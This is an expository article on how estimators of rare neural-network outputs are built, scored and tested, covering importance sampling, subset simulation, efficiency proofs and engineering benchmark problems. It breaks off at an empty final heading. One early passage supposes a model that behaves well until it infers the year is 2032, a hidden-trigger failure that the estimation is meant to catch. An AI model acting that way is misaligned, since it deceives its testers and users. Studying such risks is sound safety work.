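# How estimators of very small probabilities in neural networks are tested and scored

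## Why very small probabilities are hard to measure and hard to score

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a neural network produces a certain kind of output when that output is too rare to count. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on average, but the network may still produce a bad output on one input in a million or one in a billion. Engineers have long had the same difficulty with reliable structures, such as a bridge in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence (Beck and Zuev, 2015, *Rare Event Simulation*). Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem for language models, and several groups have since published rival estimators. It is hard to decide which estimator is best, because they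 are needed mainly where the true probability is hard to measure.

### The quantity to estimate

The formal problem starts from a fixed model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x). It also needs an input distribution D, precise enough for a computer to draw inputs from it, and a property C of the output, a test that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true probability is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn at random from D,

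and an estimator is any procedure that takes M, D and C and returns an answer, p̂.

Choosing M, D and C fixes the value of p, even if no one can compute it. The difficult judgements about what counts as a failure all go into C. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, the Berkeley group where Wu and Hilton did their work, shows that C can cover even loosely defined failures. "The model writes buggy code" becomes a formal property if a second model is given the code and outputs yes or no to whether it contains bugs, and C checks for a yes.

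Most of the experiments use a much simpler event, in which a language model ranks one particular token first. Tokens are the words or fragments of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, that the model reads and writes. The network passes the input through layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are called activations, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The program running the model can sample the next token at random, with probabilities determined by the logits, or always take the token with the highest logit (the "argmax"). Wu and Hilton use the argmax. They pick a target token, and p is the share of random inputs for which that token has the highest logit. The model is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the input. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton used the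 word "tree" as an example, counting it as the catastrophe if the model's top choice is "tree".

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's whole response to a fixed prompt has some property when the model draws its tokens at random. There are too many possible responses to add up their probabilities one by one. Even GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. This set-up is formally close to one with random inputs because, as Hilton pointed out, one can treat the model's random draws as an extra part of the input.

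### Why anyone wants the number

Very small probabilities matter partly because language models handle so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a behaviour with p = 10⁻⁶ would occur about 2,500 times daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) also argues from this scale of use.

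The other reason, which Hilton called the main one, is that a failure that occurs once in a billion test inputs may be common on the inputs that users or attackers send later. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A tester may be unable to forge a convincing newspaper from 2032, but could write a distribution that randomises the president's name and the other doubtful details, in the hope that a few of the documents lead the model to infer this, and then estimate the small probability of bad behaviour on that distribution. A listener asked why a probability measured on one distribution should carry over to an adversarial one. Hilton replied that any adversarial training has the same difficulty, because somebody has to think of plausible situations first. That seems right, and it means that a low p̂ is reassuring only about the distribution D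 used to estimate it.

### The cost of counting

The obvious estimator is naive sampling: draw n inputs from D, run the model on each, and report the fraction that gave the output. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so a single run has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs keeps the mean and divides the variance by n. The standard deviation of p̂ is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives the relative error:

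√((1 − p)/(np)), or roughly 1/√(np) when p is small.

Here np is the expected number of hits, so getting a relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits, however rare the event is. Beck and Zuev express the same result as the sample size needed for a relative error of δ, which is n = 1/(pδ²).

| True probability p | Samples needed for 10% relative error | Chance that 100,000 samples contain no hit |
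|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | about 10⁵ | practically nil |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁸ | 90% |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 10¹¹ | 99.99% |

The error in an estimate of a very small probability p must be measured relative to p, because the estimate is meaningful only if its error is small compared with p (*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, 2021). An estimate of 0 when p is 10⁻⁹ has an absolute error of only a billionth, but it is useless to anyone who expects ten billion queries, since about ten of them would produce the event.

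Naive sampling is correct on average, and its accuracy does not depend on the number of input dimensions or the shape of the set of bad inputs, which Beck and Zuev count as its main strength. But when the probability is this small, individual estimates can still be far off. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 samples, the estimate is 0 about 90% of the time, 10⁻⁵ about 9% of the time, and higher otherwise. Every estimate is therefore either 0 or at least ten times too high.

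Seeing no hits in n samples still gives an upper limit on the true probability. If that probability were u, the chance of no hits would be (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is about 3/n. Any larger probability would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication.

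If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 runs of a network, that puts an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on its probability p. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁹ takes three billion runs without the behaviour. Such runs give no lower limit, because a behaviour with p = 10⁻⁶, one with p = 10⁻⁹ and an impossible one will usually all be absent from all 100,000 runs. More generally, as Wu (2025) points out in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, testing on n random inputs reveals almost nothing about behaviours much rarer than 1/n.

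### Three ways around the cost

The probability of getting at least three heads in eight flips of a biased coin is easy to check by hand. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) uses this example with a coin that lands heads with probability 1/80. In the terms above, the input is the sequence of flips, the model counts the heads, and the property is a count of three or more. The binomial formula gives p ≈ 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, or about one sequence in 9,600. Naive sampling would need about 960,000 sequences for a relative error of 10%.

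**Importance sampling** draws from a different distribution, under which the event is common, and corrects for the change by weighting the samples. Raising the chance of heads to 1/8 produces three or more heads in about one sequence in 15. Each of these hits counts for less than 1, with a weight equal to its probability under the real coin divided by its probability under the altered one. Every head multiplies the weight by 1/10 and every tail by 79/70, so a sequence with exactly three heads has a weight of 0.0018. The estimate is the sum of the hits' weights divided by the total number of sequences. It is still correct on average, but now needs only about 1,600 sequences for 10% relative error.

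The difficulty is in choosing the loaded distribution. Beck and Zuev show that the ideal one is the original distribution restricted to the event, but constructing it requires already knowing p. A bad choice can look good. Suppose someone loads only the first three of the eight flips, to 90% heads. Nearly three quarters of the sequences are then hits, but most of the ways to get three heads involve the later flips, and the sampler rarely produces these. In a thousand sequences, the estimate will typically be about 30% of the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. On rare occasions a neglected hit turns up with an enormous weight, and the estimate jumps. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that it is easy to find cases where importance sampling does much worse than ordinary sampling.

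**Splitting** keeps the original coin and breaks the rare event into steps. At least one head has probability 0.0957; a second, given the first, 0.0435; and a third, given two, 0.0251. The product is p, and each factor is large enough to estimate by counting if enough sequences reach the step before it. Cloning provides those sequences. In Budde and colleagues' version, a sequence that opens with heads is split into seven copies, which continue independently, and a success in any copy counts as 1/7. A copy that reaches a second head can be split into five, each counting as 1/35. Beck and Zuev estimate that subset simulation, the engineers' form of the method, is about 800 times more efficient than naive sampling at p = 10⁻⁶. Splitting needs a score that rises as the event gets nearer, such as the number of heads so far. A yes-or-no property of a network's output doesn't provide one, so the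 researcher has to find a substitute inside the model. Liu and colleagues use the model's activations to choose which partial responses to copy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) copies the activations themselves instead of text.

**Activation extrapolation** can estimate p without ever producing the event. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records some internal quantity, fits a distribution to it and reads p off the tail. For the coin, the quantity could be the number of heads in each of 10,000 sequences, which will average close to 0.1. A Poisson distribution with that mean, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives three or more heads a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 50% too high. A normal distribution with the right mean and variance gives about 10⁻¹⁴, which shows that data from the middle of a distribution can be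 a very poor guide to its tail. A better approach for the coin is to cut each sequence into two halves of four flips and pair every first half with every second half. This gives 100 million combinations, of which around 10,000 contain three or more heads. The pairing is legitimate because the halves are independent. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition does much the same with two components of a language model's activations, but their independence is only an assumption, and Parulekar and Liu attribute the method's overestimates of rare events to that assumption.

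A method that relies heavily on an assumption can still be useful, because no search can find some events. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, so a method that depends on finding one returns 0, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical failure that requires twenty internal features to be active together, each of which is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, p is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding an example, but if they are always active together, p is 1/100.

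### What a comparison has to fix

Ranking these methods requires choosing a reference value, a loss, a set of targets and a budget, and each choice can change the ranking.

The reference value is used in place of the true probability. For the coin, it comes from a formula. For a network, it usually comes from naive sampling with far more runs than the estimators are allowed, but this can still produce too few hits. A billion runs on an event with p = 10⁻⁹ give one hit on average and, more than a third of the time, no hits.

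The loss turns the gap between p̂ and p into a penalty, and squared error does this badly when p is very small. If p = 10⁻⁶, an estimate ten times too high incurs a hundred times the penalty of an estimate ten times too low, and an estimate of 0 incurs only about a quarter more than the low estimate. Better losses exist, but they can rank estimators differently. Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking of two estimators could reverse when the loss changed from penalising over- and underestimates about equally to penalising underestimates much more heavily.

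Testers must also choose the targets, meaning the particular outputs and inputs to test on, and how rare the events should be. Naive sampling is adequate at p = 10⁻³, so a test set full of such events would make every more sophisticated method look unnecessary. Wu and Hilton, who worked with small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

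The compute budget matters because almost any method that is correct on average becomes accurate with enough samples. Budgets are usually measured in model calls, each of which is one run of the network on one input. Wu and Hilton allowed the equivalent of about 65,000 model calls per estimate, few enough that naive sampling returns 0 for most of their targets. Some methods also compute gradients, or train a second model before sampling, and leaving out that work makes them look more efficient than they are. Yang and colleagues include training compute when they report an average gain of more than 800-fold over naive sampling on their most verifiable events, which have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

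## What proofs of efficiency say about a single fixed network

Rare-event theorists usually judge an estimator by proving how the computation it needs grows as the event becomes rarer. Such a proof requires a family of events whose probabilities shrink towards 0. A trained network with a fixed input distribution gives only one event, with one probability p, so anyone applying such a proof to it must first choose the rest of the family.

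### Two definitions of efficiency

Let γ be a rarity parameter, so that the probability p(γ) tends to 0 as γ grows. Let Z be one sample's contribution to the estimate. Z is 0 if the sample is a miss. If it is a hit, Z is 1 in naive sampling and the sample's weight in importance sampling. The mean of Z is p, and the estimate p̂ is the average of n independent copies of Z.

An estimator has bounded relative error if Var(Z)/p² stays below some fixed number as γ grows. The sample size that gives 10% relative error then has a ceiling, however rare the event. Logarithmic efficiency is the weaker property that

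ln E[Z²] / ln p → 2 as γ → ∞.

The limit can't exceed 2, because variance is never negative, so E[Z²] is at least p². A limit of 2 means that E[Z²]/p² grows more slowly than p^(−c) for every positive c. For example, the sample size may grow in proportion to ln(1/p), but not to the hundredth root of 1/p.

Naive sampling has neither property. Z is always 0 or 1, so Z² equals Z and E[Z²] equals p. The ratio of logarithms is therefore 1, and Var(Z)/p² is (1 − p)/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

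### A normal tail, worked through

Suppose X has a standard normal distribution and the event is X > b, where b is the rarity parameter. The usual importance sampler draws from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation 1, so half of the draws exceed b. The weight of a draw x is the ratio of the two densities, e^(b²/2 − bx).

Averaging the squared weight over the shifted distribution is the same as averaging the weight itself over the original one. Writing φ for the standard normal density and completing the square in the exponent gives

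E[Z²] = ∫ e^(b²/2 − bx) φ(x) dx, over x > b, = e^(b²) · P(X > 2b).

For large b, P(X > b) is close to e^(−b²/2)/(b√(2π)). Using this approximation for both tails,

E[Z²] ≈ e^(−b²)/(2b√(2π)) and p² ≈ e^(−b²)/(2πb²), so E[Z²]/p² ≈ √(2π) · b/2.

The ratio grows without limit, so the shifted sampler does not have bounded relative error. It is still logarithmically efficient, because the ratio grows only in proportion to b, which is roughly √(2 ln(1/p)).

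| b | p | E[Z²]/p² | Shifted samples for 10% relative error | Naive samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 | about 540 | about 98 million |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 | about 690 | about 101 billion |

When the event becomes a thousand times rarer, naive sampling needs a thousand times as many samples, while the shifted sampler needs just over a quarter more. The shifted sampler's lack of bounded relative error makes very little difference here at any probability a tester is likely to care about.

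### Where the standard shift fails

The standard practice of moving the sampling distribution to the most likely form of the event can be worse than naive sampling. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples in which the variance falls more slowly than that of naive sampling, rises as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In all of these examples, the event can happen in more than one way.

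One example concerns the average of m independent terms. Each term is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1, so its mean is 0.5. The event is an average of at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The upper tail is much more likely, so the standard method changes the distribution of the terms until their mean is 1.5, and ignores the lower tail. The rare sample whose average still falls below −1.5 has an enormous weight, which makes E[Z²] grow about 2.4-fold with each additional term, while p falls by about a quarter. Adding a second sampler for the lower tail restores logarithmic efficiency. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) addresses the problem by mixing several shifted distributions.

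The same failure occurs in the normal tail example if the event becomes X > b or X < −2b. At b = 4.75, the region X < −2b has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, which adds negligibly to p. But including it raises Var(Z)/p² for the shifted sampler from 5.4 to about 6 × 10¹⁵. The ratio for naive sampling is about 10⁶, so the shifted sampler is now billions of times worse by the variance criterion.

That judgement is hard to take seriously, because nearly all of the variance comes from draws below −9.5, and a sampler centred on 4.75 produces such a draw with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. In any feasible run, the estimate would be as good as before.

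*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, by Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao, makes this argument in general. They reran Glasserman and Wang's example with 10,000 samples and up to 100 terms, where p is about 10⁻¹⁴. The supposedly bad sampler and the efficient one gave very similar estimates. The bad sampler's 95% confidence intervals contained the reference value about 92% of the time with ten terms and about 95% of the time with 30 or more. None of the ten million samples they drew from it landed in the neglected tail.

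They propose measuring the chance of a large error instead of the variance. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for every δ and ε above 0, P(|p̂ − p| > δp) eventually falls below ε, with a sample size that grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. Every logarithmically efficient estimator meets this condition, and so do some whose variance explodes. The weak version requires the condition to hold only for some δ below 1, which they defend by arguing that the right order of magnitude is often enough. But the weak version doesn't guarantee the right order of magnitude, since an estimator that always returned a thousandth of p would pass.

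The limit on the sample size is also odd, because more samples normally help. Here, a large enough sample would begin to reach the neglected region, and the enormous weights would return. Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao therefore offer their criterion as a complement to the older ones, for problems where finding every region is infeasible.

### One network, one probability

Probabilistic efficiency is still a statement about a limit, and a fixed network involves no such limit. If every member of the family is the same event, Var(Z)/p² is constant, so even naive sampling trivially has bounded relative error. Increasing the sample size does not separate good methods from bad ones either. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a fixed problem, p̂/p tends to 1 under any importance sampler that can reach every failure.

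With token inputs, p cannot shrink indefinitely. GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. If all are equally likely, every event has a probability of either 0 or at least about 10⁻⁴⁷, so taking the limit as p approaches 0 requires changing the problem.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) makes failure rarer by raising a threshold γ. The network g has normally distributed inputs X and a single numerical output, and it fails when g(X) ≥ γ. It is built from units such as ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with 0, so g is made of linear pieces. This lets an optimisation program find the most likely input in the failure region, called a dominating point. The method then discards everything beyond a flat boundary through that point and searches what remains for the next dominating point, repeating until no failures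 are left. The sampler is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

If the output exceeds every threshold with positive probability, the theorem shows that E[Z²]/p² grows at most polynomially in γ while p shrinks exponentially, so the sampler is logarithmically efficient. This guarantee applies to a neural network, but in a limit that takes γ far beyond any threshold of interest. As γ rises, the failures move outwards until they all lie in the outermost linear pieces, and the proof depends on the network's shape there. Testers usually care about failures much closer to ordinary inputs.

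For a language model, one could require the target token's logit to exceed every other logit by a margin γ. A finite set of inputs has a largest such margin, and p is exactly 0 for any γ above it. The theorem would not apply anyway, because token inputs aren't normally distributed and a transformer's attention layers aren't piecewise linear.

In their experiments, Bai and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and instead shrank the variance of the inputs. On a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the relative error of their sampler rose about fourfold as the event became rarer, compared with elevenfold for a sampler that drew inputs uniformly. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on telescope data with ten features, and estimated how often random noise changed its classification of one example. The search found 217 dominating points.

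Shrinking the noise keeps the network and the set of failures fixed, so this family of problems is better suited to questions about robustness. In the limit of vanishingly small noise, the nearest failures account for almost all of p. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* shows how far a practical test can be from that limit. The network, again with two hidden layers of 20 units, classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and the event was a misclassification of one noisy image. As the noise shrank, p fell from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the share of p beyond the first dominating point's boundary rose only from 78% to 81%. A sampler centred on that one point has been proved strongly probabilistically efficient, but at three of the four noise levels its 95% intervals contained the reference value only 87% to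 89% of the time. At the lowest noise level the figure was 95%, though the reference value there was itself uncertain by about 5%.

Increasing the network's width also gives a limit, but each width is a different network. Theorems about random weights describe a typical draw rather than the weights that training produced.

Some methods train a second model to produce the rare output. The settings of such a sampler come from earlier random runs, so its relative error is also random. Ridder and Tuffin (2012) note that the standard criteria do not fit samplers of this kind. Efficient samplers are hard to construct even when their settings are not random, so Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study samplers that need not be optimal.

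### Guarantees for one fixed problem

A guarantee can avoid limits altogether by stating an error and a confidence, such as a 95% chance that p̂ is within 10% of p. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation by the variance, gives a sufficient sample size:

n ≥ Var(Z) / (p² δ² ε),

where δ is the permitted relative error and ε the permitted chance of exceeding it. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, n is 2,000 times Var(Z)/p². That comes to about 11,000 samples for the shifted sampler at b = 4.75 and about two billion for naive sampling. These figures are cautious. If p̂ is roughly normally distributed, about a fifth as many samples will do.

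The formula is easy to apply to naive sampling, because its variance depends only on p. For an importance sampler the variance is usually unknown, but a cap on the weights can replace it, and the proof by Bai and colleagues contains one that holds at a single threshold. Suppose the search has found all r dominating points, and the nearest lies d standard deviations from the centre of the input distribution. Then no hit can have a weight above

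M = r · e^(−d²/2).

With such a cap, a standard inequality gives a confidence interval that is valid at any sample size:

p̂ ± [√(2V ln(4/α)/n) + 7M ln(4/α)/(3(n − 1))],

where V is the variance of Z in the sample and α is the permitted chance that the interval misses p. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* uses the same interval with some dominating points missing, but then its guarantee holds only in the limit. For the normal tail at b = 4.75, there is one dominating point and M is about 12 times p. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, the interval is typically about 8% of p on either side.

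For a network, the hard part is finding all the dominating points. On the digit classifier, which has only 40 hidden units, the researchers stopped the search after a week, when it had found 100, and they do not know how many remained.

The other approach for a fixed problem measures how much the sampler's distribution g differs from f_A, the input distribution restricted to failures. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence D is the average of ln(f_A(x)/g(x)) over failures x drawn from f_A. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that a sample of about e^D is necessary and sufficient for p̂/p to be close to 1 with high probability, provided that the logarithm doesn't vary too much from one failure to another. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) applies this result to a "critical sample size",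 the n at which an importance sampler reaches a chosen precision with exactly a chosen probability.

For naive sampling, f_A/g is 1/p at every failure, so e^D is 1/p, as expected. For the shifted sampler, e^D is about 5 at b = 4.75 and 6 at b = 6. Adding the remote region below −2b barely changes these values, but the variance criterion would then require about 6 × 10¹⁷ samples for a relative error of 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a coin example in which the two criteria also disagree. When 100 flips of a fair coin are reweighted to describe a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, their formulas give about 10¹⁶ samples by divergence and 3 × 10²¹ by variance.

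The divergence gives only a rough order of magnitude for the number of samples needed. At b = 4.75, the theorem guarantees an average error of 10% with about 49,000 samples, although 540 are enough. The theorem's constants were not optimized.

Beh and colleagues replaced the average logarithm with an exact condition. Along a sequence of problems, p̂/p tends to 1 if and only if f_A(x)/(n g(x)) tends to 0 in probability, where x is a randomly chosen failure and n is the sample size. Roughly, n has to be much larger than f_A(x)/g(x) for nearly all failures.

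Beh and colleagues applied this to the normal tail, using the normal sampler with the smallest divergence. At b = 4.75, this sampler has a mean of about 4.95 and a standard deviation of 0.19. As b grows, its e^D tends to about 1.5, and p̂/p tends to 1 as long as the sample size also grows, however slowly. Yet its variance is infinite, because its density falls off faster than the true one and failures far above b have enormous weights, so it fails both classical criteria. They don't conclude that variance can be ignored, and they conjecture that naive sampling, once it has enough samples to work at all, may converge faster than this sampler.

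### Why a blind estimator looks precise

In practice, people usually estimate Var(Z) from the same sample that produced p̂. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* gives an example where this variance estimate does not reveal a large error in p̂. In standard units, the event is X > 4 or X < −4.04, and the sampler is a normal distribution centred on 4. The lower region holds 46% of p, but a draw lands there with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A run of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss that region, so p̂ will be about 46% too low.

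Neither the standard error calculated from those 1,000 draws nor the true standard deviation of p̂ is close to the actual error. The standard error is about 7% of p̂. The true standard deviation is about a million times p, because it includes the enormous weights of draws that in practice never occur.

The sample variance is small because it measures only how much the observed values of Z differ from each other. The hits above 4 have fairly similar weights, and a region that the sampler has not reached adds nothing to the calculation. Repeating the run doesn't help, since every repetition misses the same region and gives nearly the same wrong answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis call the sample variance inherently unreliable as a test for convergence. Proofs of efficiency do not remove the problem, because neither bounded relative error nor logarithmic efficiency ensures that the sample variance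 is a good estimate of the true variance (L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*).

The divergence is not much help here either. Its e^D is about 10⁷, but the logarithm varies so much between the two regions that the theorem allows the required sample size to be anything from about one to more than 10¹⁴. The exact condition of Beh and colleagues is clearer, because f_A/g is around 10¹⁵ at 46% of the failures and n would have to be well above that. But calculating either quantity requires knowing where the failures are, which the sampler has failed to show.

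Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao ran a similar test on a ten-step random walk, where the event was straying too far in either direction. By symmetry, each direction contributes half of p. With 10,000 samples, a sampler that pushed the walk only upwards gave an estimate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of about ±7%. A sampler that covered both directions gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, with an interval of about ±12%. Choosing the sampler with the narrower interval would therefore mean choosing the one that misses half of p.

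## Test problems whose failure probability is already known

Symmetry revealed the error in that random walk. Reliability engineers check their estimators in a similar way, by testing them on problems where p is already known from a formula or a long calculation.

Engineers describe each problem by a limit-state function g, which is positive for a safe input and 0 or negative for a failure. The failure probability is then p = Pr[g(X) ≤ 0], where X is the random input. For a beam, g might be the permitted deflection minus the actual deflection. Engineers often quote the reliability index β = −Φ⁻¹(p) instead of p, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Indices of 3, 4.75 and 6 correspond to failure probabilities of 1.3 × 10⁻³, 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

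### A flat boundary

The simplest test problem adds up d independent standard normal inputs and fails when the sum is too large:

g(x) = β√d − (x₁ + … + x_d).

The sum has a standard deviation of √d, so p = Φ(−β) for any number of inputs. The boundary between safe and failed inputs is flat, and its nearest point is a distance β from the centre of the input distribution. The first-order reliability method (FORM), an old engineering shortcut, finds the nearest boundary point on any problem and returns Φ(−β) as if the boundary were flat, so its answer is exact here.

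Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tested it on a vibrating oscillator and a five-storey building in an earthquake. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, Zuev (2015) tested it on the flat boundary, where the exact probability is known, with 1,000 inputs and p = 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰ (β ≈ 6.3).

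The method first draws 3,000 random inputs and keeps the 300 with the lowest g. It grows each of these into a chain of ten inputs by making random changes, and rejects any change that would take g back above the 300th lowest value. This gives 3,000 inputs from a region with a probability of about 0.1. Each repeat of the step makes the region's probability about ten times smaller. In one of Zuev's runs, 582 of the 3,000 inputs were failures after nine steps, so the estimate was 0.1⁹ × 582/3,000, or 1.94 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 50% too high.

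Over 100 runs of about 27,000 samples each, the subset simulation estimates averaged 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a coefficient of variation (relative error) of 0.74. Naive sampling would need about 14 billion samples to match the error of a single run. That error is still large, and reducing it to 10% would take the average of about 55 runs, or 1.5 million samples. The shifted importance sampler from the normal tail example would need only about 730 samples to reach 10%. A flat boundary is ideal for that sampler, so this problem can confirm that subset simulation works but can't demonstrate its advantages.

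### Several ways to fail

The four-branch series system does show why. It has two standard normal inputs, and g is the smallest of four expressions:

- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- x₁ − x₂ + 6/√2
- x₂ − x₁ + 6/√2

Each expression describes one way to fail, and all four failure regions begin three units from the centre. The first two regions have curved boundaries and contribute about 0.9 × 10⁻³ each. The last two have flat boundaries and contribute Φ(−3) each, which brings the total to about 4.5 × 10⁻³. An importance sampler centred on the nearest point of one flat boundary will usually find only that region in 1,000 draws, so its estimate will be about 30% of p.

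*Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) uses the same formula but counts an input as a failure only when g is below −4, which lowers p to 5.596 × 10⁻⁹. The flat boundaries move out to 5.8 units and the curved ones to 7, so the curved regions now hold only about 0.02% of p, and an estimator could miss both of them and still score almost perfectly.

RP111, from a public collection kept by the Dutch research organisation TNO, is a better version for testing rare failures. It also has two inputs and four separate failure regions, with p = 7.83 × 10⁻⁷, so ten million naive samples would give about eight failures. Researchers are still working on problems with multiple failure regions, as the titles of *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) and *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) show.

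Subset simulation can miss regions too. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, pointed out that it depends on easily overlooked assumptions about the shape of the failure region. According to *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020), the standard version assumes that the intermediate regions gradually take on the shape of the final one.

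A problem with one input can break that assumption. Let x be standard normal and let g be the smaller of 5 − x and 5(x + 4). Failure then means x ≥ 5 or x ≤ −4. The total failure probability p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the left side accounts for 99% of it. But g falls steadily as x goes from 0 to 5, whereas on the left it rises until x = −2.5 and then falls steeply. With 1,000 samples per step, the tenth with the lowest g after the first step come almost entirely from the right. In about 57% of runs they include none from the left, and since every later sample descends from them, the run's estimate ends near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundredth of p. Repeating the run would expose the error here, because the other 43% of runs reach the left side. If the drop on the left were ten times steeper, about 96% of runs would miss the left side.

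### A hundred inputs

Another problem in TNO's collection, RP63, defeats methods that rely on the nearest failure. It has 100 standard normal inputs, and

g(x) = 0.1(x₂² + … + x₁₀₀²) − x₁ − 4.5.

When every input is 0, g is −4.5, so the point with the highest probability density is a failure. With only three inputs, a formula like this would almost always give a failure, but with 100 inputs, random draws almost never fall near the centre. The 99 squares add up to 99 on average, which makes the first term about 9.9, and p is 3.77 × 10⁻⁴. In a typical failure, the squares add up to about 68 and x₁ is about 2.3.

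FORM badly overestimates p here, putting it at almost 1, because the centre is itself a failure and the nearest boundary point is at x₁ = −4.5, with every other input at 0. An importance sampler centred on that point produces failures even less often than naive sampling, about once in 50 billion draws, so in practice it returns 0. Naive sampling gets within 10% of p with about 265,000 samples.

The flat boundary in 1,000 dimensions doesn't test for this, because only one direction matters. A problem can have many inputs without being high-dimensional in the sense that causes trouble.

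### A queue that overflows

Queues provide exact answers for discrete inputs. Suppose that each event is an arrival with probability 1/3 or a departure with probability 2/3. The queue starts with one customer, and it fails if it reaches length L before it empties. Let h(k) be the probability of failure from length k. The next event changes the length to k + 1 or k − 1, so

h(k) = h(k + 1)/3 + 2h(k − 1)/3, with h(0) = 0 and h(L) = 1.

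The solution is h(k) = (2ᵏ − 1)/(2ᴸ − 1). With one customer at the start, p = h(1) = 1/(2ᴸ − 1), which is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for L = 20 and 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for L = 30.

The best simple importance sampler swaps the probabilities of an arrival and a departure. About half of its runs then overflow, all with the same weight, so 100 runs give a relative error of 10% however large L is (an example of bounded relative error). Raising the chance of an arrival further, to 90%, makes 89% of runs overflow, but the variance becomes infinite for any L of 4 or more. Overflows in the original queue usually involve many ups and downs, which this sampler seldom produces, and each extra pair of an arrival and a departure multiplies the weight by about 2.5. Most estimates are therefore too low, so a high overflow rate does not show that an importance sampler is accurate.

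A queue is an easier test of splitting, because its current length measures exactly how close a run is to failure, and nothing else about the past affects what happens next. In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, Au, Ching and Beck used a variant of subset simulation that splits trajectories for problems of this type, in which a system fails if it ever crosses a limit.

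### Twenty problems, thirty-nine methods

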